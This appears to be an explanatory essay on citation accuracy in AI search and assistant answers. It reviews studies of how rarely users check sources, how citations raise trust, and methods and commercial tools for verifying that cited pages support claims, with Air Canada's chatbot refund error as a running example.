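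People using chatbots seem to look at sources more often, though still not much. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. Participants were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, apparently because it sounded plausible.

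Some people who don't click a link still check the answer by searching again, which Pew would record as continued searching. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on when people check a chatbot's answers, reports that pilot participants had a button to a version of DuckDuckGo without AI summaries but abandoned it and went to Google instead. Someone who does that at home may end up comparing one AI answer with another.

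Not checking is often reasonable too. Many searches are about things like kick-off times or film casts, where a mistake does little harm. None of these studies recorded the stakes, so they don't show whether people check more when it matters. Someone who wants to check may also be unable to. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists lack of database access, time, language proficiency and domain knowledge as obstacles in health, and notes that users already have a convenient answer before they face the task of checking it.

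### Citations raise trust, even bad ones

Experiments suggest that links can affect even readers who ignore them, so a link-only design may leave those readers worse off. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a preregistered, randomized experiment on a large sample representative of the US population. Participants trusted AI search less than traditional search on average, but adding links and citations significantly raised their trust in it, even when they were incorrect or made up.

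Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller experiment, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, in which 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. About half of those who saw citations got links to relevant pages, found by searching Google for the text of the answer. The rest got links left over from other participants' questions.

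Answers without citations had an average trust score of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so one citation raised trust about as much as five did.

Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that the increase in trust held even for random citations, but their evidence for this seems weak. In their regression, a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points and a random one raised it by 0.27 less, a gain of about 0.13. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so a gain that small could easily be chance. *Human Trust in AI Search* is much better evidence that bad citations raise trust.

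Participants in the experiment checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), where checking meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. Even this light check made some difference. Answers whose random citations people had hovered over scored 7.55, no better than answers with no citations. People who check also tend to be more suspicious to begin with, so what they saw may not fully explain the lower score.

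Ding and colleagues expected participants to trust later answers less after hovering over a random link, but found no significant drop in trust. The test was weak because participants checked so few links, but it gives no support to the idea that users learn which assistants to doubt from a few bad links.

Hovering over a link can reveal that it leads to an unrelated site, but not the errors that Xu and colleagues found, where the page is usually on the right topic and lacks the claim or gives a different figure. The address of the "Bereavement travel" page would have looked appropriate to Moffatt.

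### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer that errors happen may make some people more careful with a medical or financial answer. It may also help the provider in court, as prominent warnings seem to have done for AI providers in China. But the Canadian tribunal saw no reason why Air Canada's customers should have to double-check its website.

It is harder to say whether a disclaimer changes what readers do. Ding and colleagues varied only the citations, so their results don't show whether a warning would have cancelled out the extra trust. An obvious weakness of a general notice is that it doesn't identify the wrong sentence. The same words would appear under the 3,141 overviews in which every claim had support and the 64 in which none did.

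A reader who took the notice seriously would also have a lot to check. The median overview in the audit had 12 claims and 8 cited pages. At an 11% failure rate, someone checking claims at random would find nothing wrong about eight times out of nine, and would need to check around 38 claims to find one that a cited page contradicted. A warning doesn't improve those odds, and giving up after a few tries is an understandable response to them.

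Readers can't easily share the work of checking, either. Xu and colleagues compared overviews for queries that trended on more than one day. When the same query produced an overview both times, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of cited pages in 0.24%. Many of the underlying facts were presumably the same, but a person who carefully checked the first overview would have checked different text and links from those a later reader saw.

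## The view that software should test every cited claim before delivery

The company that runs an assistant can check every answer, because each one passes through its servers before anyone reads it. Even if few readers open the links, a program can open all of them, including those behind the last few claims in a long answer.

Microsoft made this argument when it announced a checking tool in March 2024. It said that unsupported output is inherent to generative models, that operators can reduce it through monitoring, and that finding it requires checking more than people can check by hand. Microsoft sells the tool, so it is not neutral, but the low click rates support its point about scale.

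A separate check also needs only the finished text and the linked pages, so an operator can switch models without rebuilding the check. Onweller and colleagues add that trusting a model to cite accurately on its own risks bias.

A check before delivery has seven steps:

1. Parse the draft to find its text and links.
2. Split the text into claims.
3. Restore the names, dates and other context that each claim took from its surroundings.
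4. Tie each claim to one or more links.
5. Fetch the linked pages.
6. Judge whether the pages support the claim.
7. Deliver the claim, repair it or hold it back.

Most of the research is about judging whether a page supports a claim. But if the software first garbles the claim or pairs it with the wrong page, even a perfect verifier will misjudge the answer.

### Whole sentences or single facts

The simplest unit to check is the sentence. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation for a commercial checking tool, treats each sentence as one claim that passes or fails as a whole. In its example, "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" fails because the year is wrong, even though the founders are right.

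*FActScore* (2023) popularized a smaller unit, the atomic fact, which is a short statement with a single piece of information. A model splits the answer into atomic facts, and a verifier compares each one with a chosen source. The score is then

score = (facts the source supports) / (all facts in the answer)

With this method, the sentence about Google's founding might score two out of three. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the score, including that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact and that every fact matters equally. The second assumption fits the Air Canada reply poorly, because the existence of bereavement fares would count as much as the false promise of a refund after travel.

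It is also unclear how finely to split a sentence into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This splits naturally into one claim per state, but a program could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson did not evaluate how finely claims were split, partly because earlier studies had found that finer claims don't consistently improve fact-checking.

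A verifier that checks a long sentence as a whole may find evidence for one part and approve the rest without support. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports in its error analysis that this happened repeatedly with multipart claims. Splitting the second sentence of the Air Canada reply at "or" would guard against this by isolating the part that the policy page contradicts.

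But splitting a sentence into facts also gives the verifier more chances to raise a false alarm. If the verifier wrongly flags 5% of supported facts, and rejects a sentence when any of its facts is flagged, it will wrongly reject about 19% of fully supported four-fact sentences, assuming the errors are independent (1 − 0.95⁴). This may be why splitting lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points in *AtomCite* (2026), which therefore checks claims whole.

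The best unit to check probably depends on the text. *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for medical fact-checking, splits "X can cause drowsiness, dizziness, and confusion" into three claims, because a page might list only two of the effects. In clinical case descriptions, it keeps chains of cause and effect together. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a compromise in which the verifier checks each fact, then rechecks it with the full claim as context.

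### Restoring context without changing the claim

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can leave one that nobody could check. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in 1921. Cutting it at "and" produces "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". One rule then detects that the subject is only a pronoun, and another puts the name back. *VERISCORE* (2024) tries to prevent this by showing the model up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after.

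A claim can also look complete when it is missing context. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supported government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out electric vehicles, so a fact-checker that searched the web might find Smith opposing regulation of health care and call the claim false.

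They tested how often this matters by writing the fullest possible version of each claim, searching for evidence on both versions, and comparing the verdicts. When they extracted claims with Claimify, their own method, and searched with Google, the verdicts disagreed for 11.5% of claims. Some of those disagreements may come only from running two separate searches. Verdicts should disagree less often in a citation check, because the page is already fixed and a page about the podcast will rarely mention Smith's views on health care.

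Claimify uses a language model in three stages. It first discards opinions and other unverifiable text. It then looks for ambiguity, such as "They will update the policy next year", and assesses whether readers would agree on the meaning, given the question and the surrounding text. If they would, it rewrites the sentence and splits it into claims, often with inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show a later checker which words weren't in the answer.

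Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o throughout.

| Method | Extracted claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable details that the claims cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

Both columns matter for a check before delivery. About one in nine of the claims DnD extracted did not follow from the text, so a verifier would be checking things the assistant never said. VeriScore's claims were faithful but left out 44% of the details, which would reach the user unchecked. Claimify had the best balance but still missed about one detail in eight. These results come from GPT-4o, an old model, and current models may well do better.

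Claimify also drops a whole sentence if it can't resolve an ambiguity, even if other parts are clear. That is a cautious choice for someone collecting claims to fact-check, but an operator who skipped those sentences would deliver them untested.

The model that rewrites a claim may also correct it. If an answer gives the wrong year, the model can replace it with the right one, and the verifier then passes a claim that the user never sees. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore uses a prompt that instructs the model to copy claims exactly, however implausible they look. The same system extracts at most ten claims per answer, fewer than the 12 in the median AI Overview.

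### Which link belongs to which claim

People and AI models often put one citation at the end of several sentences. A checking program has to determine how many of those sentences the citation covers, and whether it also covers any that follow.

People can check cited claims carefully, but they are slow. For *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), annotators split sentences into facts and assigned each citation only to the facts it concerned. This took about 36 seconds per sentence, plus another 48 seconds to settle disagreements.

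Onweller and colleagues use a fixed rule, called backward attribution, that applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, instead have a language model read the report and decide whether a sentence relies on its own citation, one nearby, one from an earlier section, or none. They tell the model in the prompt not to assume that a nearby citation covers a specific fact unless it clearly does.

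The choice would have decided the Air Canada case. The link was in the reply's first sentence and the error was in the second.

| Rule | Would it test the refund claim against the policy page? | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test only sentences that contain a link | No | Ignores every other sentence |
| Apply a link to earlier uncited sentences | No, because the claim comes after the link | May hold a link responsible for sentences it was never meant to support |
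| Let a model choose from the context | Probably | The model can choose wrongly |
| Test every claim against every linked page | Yes | A claim can pass even though its own link doesn't support it |

Testing every claim against every source seems the safest way to stop false statements, but it doesn't establish that the link beside a sentence leads to the page that supports it. A careful operator would therefore record which page supported each claim and move the link if necessary.

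### A worked example and its results

Onweller and colleagues' method covers most of the procedure. They built it to evaluate research agents, assistants that run many searches and write a long report with citations.

The agent writes its report in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for links and headings. The parser tidies the spacing and removes blocks of computer code so that brackets in the code aren't mistaken for citations. It then builds a syntax tree, a structured map of the document, and searches it for citations in several formats, including inline links, footnotes and numbered references. A range such as 1–3 becomes three citations. The parser follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so the same report always gives the same result.

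The parser then splits the text into sentences and ties links to them by backward attribution. The software fetches each distinct address once, even if the report cites it many times. For each pair of sentence and page, it scores whether the link works, whether the page's topic is relevant and whether the page supports the factual claim. Using this software as a check before delivery would require a final step that decides what to do with the failures. Onweller and colleagues recommend building citation monitoring into agents.

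They applied it to 14 models, with questions from a pool of 130.

| Model | Queries that produced a cited report | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
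| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
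| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models, but according to the judge, the cited page supported the claim for 24% of the worst model's citations and 77% of the best model's.

These support scores are far below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found for AI Overviews, probably in part because of the method. Onweller and colleagues score each link separately instead of accepting support from any cited page, so a sentence that needs two pages, like the one about ferry fares and bicycles, would count as two failures. Backward attribution may add more failures by attaching links to sentences that the model wrote from something other than the linked page.

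How much of each page the judge received also matters. The topic test had a limit of 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues state no limit for the test of factual support, but their pseudocode passes the same page content to both. If the limit applied there too, facts beyond it would have counted as missing, and the true scores would be higher. The researchers calibrated the factual judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often they agreed with it.

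The samples also look small. Success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% can't come from 130 queries but could come from 30. If there were 30, Pixtral Large's scores are based on about five reports. The overall gap between working links and supported facts is too large to be due to sampling chance, but the ranking of individual models may be.

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls an agent could make, from 2 to 150. A tool call is one use of a tool such as web search. GPT-5.4's support score fell from 78.6% with 2 calls to 45.9% with 10, stayed between 35% and 43% from 30 to 100, and dropped to 16.7% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The two models' average drop was 42 percentage points (given as "42%" in the paper). Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout.

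They attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model combining more pages confuses which fact came from where. This is plausible, but reports that draw on more searching may also contain more specific claims, which are harder to support. Under either explanation, a check is more useful for long reports but also more disruptive, because if only 16.7% of citations are supported, five out of six would go to repair.

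### Errors that enter between agents

Many research agents are made up of several agents. A searcher finds pages and summarizes them, a researcher writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone and try to find out which agent distorted the information.

They take a sentence from one agent's output and compare it only with what that agent received. The sentence can go wrong in four ways:

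- **Hallucination:** nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the support comes from a note that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the note had a citation and the agent dropped it.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all.

They applied this to three open-source systems on 20 research questions, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. Its labels matched human annotators' labels on 76% of 50 sentences, which is accurate enough to show broad patterns but not small differences.

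| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searcher, extracted snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter (drafts chapters) | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The figures are the share of sampled outputs that contain a mistake. Agents that handled one page at a time had the lowest shares. AI-Q's searcher summaries, which combine several pages, were wrong far more often than the single-page summaries in the other two systems. The choice of model also matters, and it differs between systems. AI-Q uses a small model for its researcher and GPT-5.2 for its orchestrator, while TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout.

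Hirsch and colleagues then traced bad sentences in the final reports to their origin. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors started with the orchestrator, and about 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, mostly dropped citations. The tracing may overstate the orchestrator's share, because it begins there and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then lost the citation, the tracing counts only the orchestrator's error.

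One of their examples shows why a final check has to go back to the original page. AI-Q's search tool summarized some articles about a new US Space Force office and added that the office would put its tracking data into shared databases, a claim that appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated the claim with links to the articles, and the orchestrator repeated it from the researcher. The final report therefore cited real articles on the right topic for a fabricated claim.

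Checking the report against the original articles could catch that claim, but checking it against the researcher's notes would not. Checking the original text also catches figures that appear elsewhere in the agent's material but not on the cited page. In another example, a researcher took figures on pension funds from other documents and cited only an OECD survey that didn't support them.

Hirsch and colleagues also tried two fixes on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator raw snippets instead of the researchers' notes, and the other added a single instruction not to use information without citations. Each raised citation recall from 64.5% to just under 70%. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the recall gains are promising but uncertain.

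### Checking tools on the market

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell what they call grounding checks, which an operator can run before showing an answer. Their documentation describes similar designs.

| | Google check grounding | Azure groundedness detection | Amazon Bedrock contextual grounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source text | Up to 200 passages of 10,000 characters each | 55,000 characters | 100,000 characters |
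| Answer | 4,096 tokens (words and full stops) | 7,500 characters | 5,000 characters |
| Result | Support score from 0 to 1, with citations | Supported or not, with a percentage unsupported | Scores for grounding and for relevance to the question |
| Threshold | For attaching a citation, 0.6 by default | None described | Set by the operator, from 0 to 0.99 |
| After a failure | The operator decides | Optional automatic correction | Block the answer or only report the problem |

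Google Cloud says its checking tool responds in under half a second, which is fast enough for a chatbot to check every answer. The tool also recognizes sentences that need no support, such as "Here is what I found." In one example, the answer correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic* but says the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The sentence about the cast gets no citation, even though Winslet was in the film, and the answer scores 0.54.

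*Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses bank fees as an example. The source gives 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, but the answer gives it as the transaction charge. Because the source gives that number for a different charge, the answer counts as ungrounded. With a threshold of 0.7, the tool blocks any answer that scores lower on either measure and shows a preset message instead. AWS's launch post suggests a high threshold for customer-facing financial applications, where errors are less tolerable.

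Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* offers a fast mode for live products and a slower one that includes explanations with its results. The feature works only in English, and Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* still labels it a preview. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, operators who want the explanations must supply their own GPT-4 Turbo model, which is now very old.

These tools do only part of a citation check. None of the documentation describes opening the links in an answer. The operator supplies the source text, so the verdict is only as reliable as that text. If AI-Q's developers supplied the researcher's notes as the source, the Space Force claim would pass. AWS pools all the sources in a request, so its score can't show whether a particular link supports a particular sentence. Google's tool connects sentences to passages, and an operator could use those connections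 to replace the links in the draft.

A threshold for the whole answer can also miss a single serious error. Google's support score approximates the share of claims that are supported, so an answer with 12 claims, one of them false, might score around 0.92 and pass any ordinary cutoff. Google also offers a separate score for each sentence, which seems better for checking citations.

Checking before delivery also conflicts with streaming, where the user sees words as the model writes them. AWS warns that an irrelevant answer may then reach the user before the tool flags it. An operator that wants to stop bad answers has to hold the text until the check finishes.

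Operators should also test the length limits of their checking tools. In March 2025, a customer reported that Azure's tool flagged an unsupported text of 750 characters but passed one of 751, although the documented limit was 7,500 (J C, 2025, *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*). This is one unconfirmed report about a preview version. Such a fault would be hard to notice in use because the longer answers would appear to pass.

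Microsoft lists customer-support chatbots among the intended uses, and in its example an assistant quotes an interest rate of 5% when the source gives 4.5%. The same kind of check could compare a refund reply like Air Canada's with the policy page. But the vendors don't document how many customer-service assistants run these checks on live answers, or how many only log failures.

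## The view that citations should be made correct as the answer is written

A citation check finds a bad citation only after the model has written it, and the operator then has to repair the claim while the user waits. On the third view, most of these errors come from the way assistants write. A typical assistant reads several long documents and adds links as it writes, without tying its sentences to particular passages. A process that did so would produce fewer errors.

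Making citations correct as the answer is written would also help when the checker fails. If 11% of an assistant's claims are unsupported and the checker misses one in five of them, about 2.2% of all its claims reach users with a bad citation. Halving the errors in the draft halves both that figure and the number of repairs, even with the same checker. One fix that Hirsch and colleagues tried on AI-Q improved citation precision in this way, by giving the orchestrator source snippets to write from.

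### Choosing the passages before writing

Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenT*, describe an assistant for staff at Bloomberg. They had first run a month-long pilot of an ordinary RAG assistant, with 55 users and about 4,000 questions. It invented web addresses, cited real documents that didn't contain the claim, and cited documents so long that users struggled to find the relevant text. The new system works in four steps:

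1. It sends the question to the company's wikis, manuals and other sources, and collects the documents they return.
2. A language model copies out the relevant passages word for word, with the address of each one. It doesn't answer the question yet.
3. A program compares each passage with the document at that address. If more than 70% of the passage's five-word sequences appear there, it keeps the passage. If fewer do, it cuts the passage down to the part that matches. If none do, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and corrects the address, or drops the passage if it can't find it.
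4. The model writes the answer from the remaining passages alone, with a citation after every sentence.

Before the third step's corrections, Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong address for 24% of passages and the larger Llama-3.3-70B for 13.5%, although both models only had to copy text and say where it came from.

Kabra and colleagues tested the system on about 500 questions from the pilot and compared it with two prompts that asked the model to cite as it wrote.

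| Method | Cites a document the experts chose (8B / 70B) | Cites an address that was not retrieved (8B / 70B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 52% / 73% | 31% / 18% |
| Prompt to cite every sentence | 47% / 71% | 54% / 23% |
| EvidenT | 77% / 93% | 0% / 0% |

Answers took about 12 seconds on average, compared with 10 for the ordinary assistant. The delay is short because the second model call reads only a few passages.

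These are good results for finding the right document, but an answer can cite the right document and still misstate it. Kabra and colleagues also didn't compare EvidenT with a citation check. They ruled out systems that verify each claim with a model because they estimated that such systems take two to three times as long. In five months of live use by more than 200 people, EvidenT's rate of positive feedback was 28% higher than the earlier assistant's, though Kabra and colleagues caution that other changes may have contributed.

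The matching rule seems too loose for policies and prices. A 30-word passage has 26 five-word sequences, and one wrong word in the middle breaks five of them. The other 21 (81%) still match, so the program would keep a passage in which the model had copied "90 days" as "30 days". An easy fix would be to use the model's copy only to locate the passage, and then take the text from the document.

A larger gap is that no step compares the final answer with the passages. This may not have mattered much in the tests, because about 98% of the ten-word sequences in the answers also appeared in the cited documents, compared with roughly 30% with an ordinary prompt. Text that close to its source is unlikely to distort it, but it is also little more than a set of quotations. Kabra and colleagues say that EvidenT isn't meant for synthesis or heavy paraphrase. It is better suited to answering what a policy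 says than which of two fares would be cheaper for a particular trip.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, give the model more freedom. The model first marks relevant spans of text, which can be shorter than a sentence, in the documents. It then sorts the spans into groups, one for each sentence it plans to write, and writes each sentence from its group, which becomes the sentence's citation. The researchers compared this method with a prompt from the ALCE benchmark that has the model write an answer and cite whole documents in one pass, and they asked people to judge the results.

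| Task | Method | Sentences with full support | Time to check one text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions | ALCE prompt | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answering questions | Attribute First | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Summarizing documents | ALCE prompt | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summarizing documents | Attribute First | 79.9% | 22 seconds |

The summaries were probably better than they look, because the judges compared the ALCE sentences with whole documents but the Attribute First sentences with short spans, which is a harder test. Of the 109 sentences they marked as unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the next one. Checking against the whole page would pass some of these.

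Still, the model sometimes added details that weren't in its chosen spans. It had been told to use only those spans, but it could see the surrounding text as it wrote. The method also needs several model calls, so it is slower and costs more than writing in one pass.

### Verifying the evidence before the final answer

Another option is to test the material that goes into the answer. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, do this in three stages:

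1. The model drafts an answer with citations from five retrieved passages. A separate natural language inference model tests each statement against the passages it cites, and the system discards the ones that fail.
2. The model goes through the passages one at a time. If it considers a passage useful, it answers the question from that passage alone. The inference model tests these statements too, and software attaches the passage's number to those that pass.
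3. The model merges the surviving statements into one answer. It may reorder them, remove repetition and combine citations, but its instructions forbid changing the content.

Qian and colleagues tested this method, VeriCite, with five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They scored citations by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. VeriCite averaged between 50 and 59, depending on the model, while the best of four other methods averaged between 44 and 50. Its answers were about as accurate overall as those from other methods, but worse on ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, possibly because a good explanation contains statements that no single passage makes.

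When the researchers removed the inference model from VeriCite, citation F1 on one question set fell from 77.7 to 68.9, while the accuracy of the answers barely changed. Much of the gain in citation quality therefore came from this verifier, and VeriCite is partly a citation check that runs earlier. In a test on 200 questions, the separate inference model also worked better than having Llama 3 check its own statements, with an F1 of 80.1 compared with 73.0.

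The last stage is a weak point because the model rewrites text that has already passed verification. The verifier had found support for every statement that entered this stage, yet citation recall for the final answers on the same question set was only 81%, so about one sentence in five lacked full support. Some of that may be noise in the scoring, but the rewriting probably also introduced errors that only a test of the finished text would catch, such as merging two statements and keeping one citation.

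### Having software insert the quotation

With EvidenT, the model types out a passage and a program searches for it afterwards. A system can also avoid having the model type the passage. Anthropic's *Citations* describes such a feature for developers building on its Claude models.

The developer supplies the documents, and the software splits them into sentences. As Claude writes, it adds pointers to these sentences in a fixed format. The software then replaces each pointer with the exact source text and its location. In the documentation's example, the citation for the words "the grass is green" gives the source sentence, "The grass is green.", and its position in the document, characters 0 to 20. Google's search annotations give only the address of a page, so the reader has to find the passage.

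The model chooses which sentence to cite but can't misquote it or invent an address. In May 2026 Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the supplied documents. The company also reports that the feature gave better citation recall and precision than prompting alone. Users can read the answer and its citations as they stream in, which they can't do if the operator holds the text for a check.

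The guarantee covers only the pointers that the model adds, so developers who use the feature to extract data have to check that each field has a citation. If they request only structured data, the model may produce few citations or none. The feature also can't cite a scanned PDF that has no extractable text.

A more serious objection is that an exact quotation can sit beside a sentence it doesn't support. A customer support chatbot, one of the uses Anthropic lists for this feature, could still promise a refund after travel, as Air Canada's did, and attach a genuine sentence from the policy saying that the airline offers bereavement fares. The model may also have selected its answer first and then a quotation to go with it.

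The usual reply is that quotations make such errors easier to see. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about Anthropic's feature and an earlier design by Matt Yeung called Deterministic Quoting, argues that users get fairly robust protection because they can confirm that the quoted text really came from the documents. That is true of the quotation's origin, but users still have to judge whether the quotation supports the sentence next to it, although with far less reading. The judges in the *Attribute First* study needed roughly half the time when the citations were short, but they were paid to check, and most people who use AI search don't check citations.

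### Approved wording and coded rules

Only a small part of what a company's chatbot writes commits the company to something, such as a refund, a price or a deadline. An operator can have staff write and approve those sentences instead of letting the model generate them. When a question matches, the software inserts the approved text with a link to the right page. Under this system, the airline's chatbot could have promised a refund after travel only if someone at the airline had approved that promise.

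Approved wording covers only the questions that staff foresaw. Moffatt applied after one flight and before the next, and a list of answers for "before travel" and "after travel" might not have covered his case. The software can also match a question to the wrong answer. Defenders can reply that the chatbot should hand over to a person when no approved answer fits. That is safe, but it loses some of the convenience that made the company want a chatbot.

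Coded rules can handle combinations that nobody wrote an answer for. Amazon sells a tool for this called Automated Reasoning checks. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the customer uploads a policy document and a language model turns it into variables and logical rules. Staff review the rules, test them on sample questions and deploy a fixed version. When the assistant drafts an answer, another model translates the draft into the same variables, and a logic program tests whether it is consistent with the rules.

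AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* demonstrates this with an invented company, Unicorn Airlines, whose customers must correct a misspelled name by email within 24 hours of buying a ticket. A customer at the airport wants to make the correction in person, and the model drafts an answer allowing this at any time. The tool marks the draft as invalid, shows which rule it breaks, and suggests that the answer would be valid if the customer used email. The operator's software can then send the rule back to the model for a new answer.

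Air Canada's policy would need a rule that a customer who has finished travelling can't get the reduced fare. In the chatbot's reply, such a customer can get it. This contradicts the rule, so the tool should reject the reply, even though the sentence has no link. The tool still tests a draft, but it uses rules that staff prepared in advance, so it doesn't have to find and read a page for each answer. *VERAFI* (2025) applies rules earlier, by putting them in the prompt to guide the writing.

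The step most prone to error is translating ordinary language into logic. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe a system that translates each answer several times and compares the results. They report soundness above 99%, so the system very rarely certifies an answer that breaks the rules. That figure doesn't measure how often the system fails to reach a verdict, which can happen when it finds the translation ambiguous.

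A valid result also covers only what the variables capture. In AWS's example, the tool might accept a student's claim that a fake doctor's note allows late homework, if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The tool doesn't block anything by itself, works only in US English, adds delay and can't check an answer as it streams.

Research on AI agents suggests a limit to what rules can enforce. *PolicyGuard* (2026) examined the airline policy from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests. It found that 29 of the policy's 43 requirements depend on the conversation (for example, whether the customer confirmed a change) or on an earlier look-up. A rule that checks only the agent's proposed action can't enforce those requirements.

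In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) turned the same policy into a gate that refuses forbidden actions. With the gate, a 235-billion-parameter model completed 54% of tasks, up from 39%. A 35-billion-parameter model, which rarely broke the policy anyway, completed the same share as before. On another benchmark, the gate had to interpret free text to decide whether an action was due, and enforcing its decisions made the smaller model perform worse than it did with no gate. Rules therefore seem to suit questions with a definite answer, such as whether the customer has already flown. A gate on actions alone would not have helped Moffatt, because the chatbot only made a promise.

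Someone also has to update the rules when the airline changes its policy page. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, each guardrail refers to a particular version of the coded policy. If nobody updates the rules, the tool will keep approving answers that the linked page now contradicts. A citation check that fetches the live page wouldn't have this problem.

The company can reduce the risk by making one team responsible for both, and by rebuilding and retesting the rules whenever the page changes. Better tools may make this easier. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS announced automated help for improving a policy, and acknowledged that the results are only as good as the policy's definition. The upkeep seems manageable for a few refund rules, but nobody could write the rules for an assistant that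 answers from the open web.

### Citing while writing compared with citing afterwards

Saxena and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two approaches. They tested four methods that cite while writing and four that add or verify citations after drafting, nearly all with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. They used four datasets: ALCE (questions with short source documents), LongBench-Cite (questions with long source documents), REASONS (scientific citations) and FEVER (single claims to verify). Two were built for citing while writing and two for citing afterwards, so the researchers adapted each dataset to work for both.

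They scored citations against a list of correct sources for each item. Correctness combines precision and recall against that list, and coverage is the share of listed sources that appear in the answer. The table lists correctness, then coverage, for a simple retrieval method and for a more advanced method of each kind.

| Dataset | Simple, while writing | Simple, afterwards | Advanced, while writing | Advanced, afterwards |
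| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALCE | 32% / 34% | 34% / 62% | 21% / 37% | 42% / 75% |
| LongBench-Cite | 17% / 58% | 9% / 78% | 12% / 65% | 12% / 78% |
| REASONS | 28% / 80% | 27% / 81% | 27% / 97% | 26% / 99% |
| FEVER | 77% / 70% | 67% / 75% | 94% / 27% | 77% / 74% |

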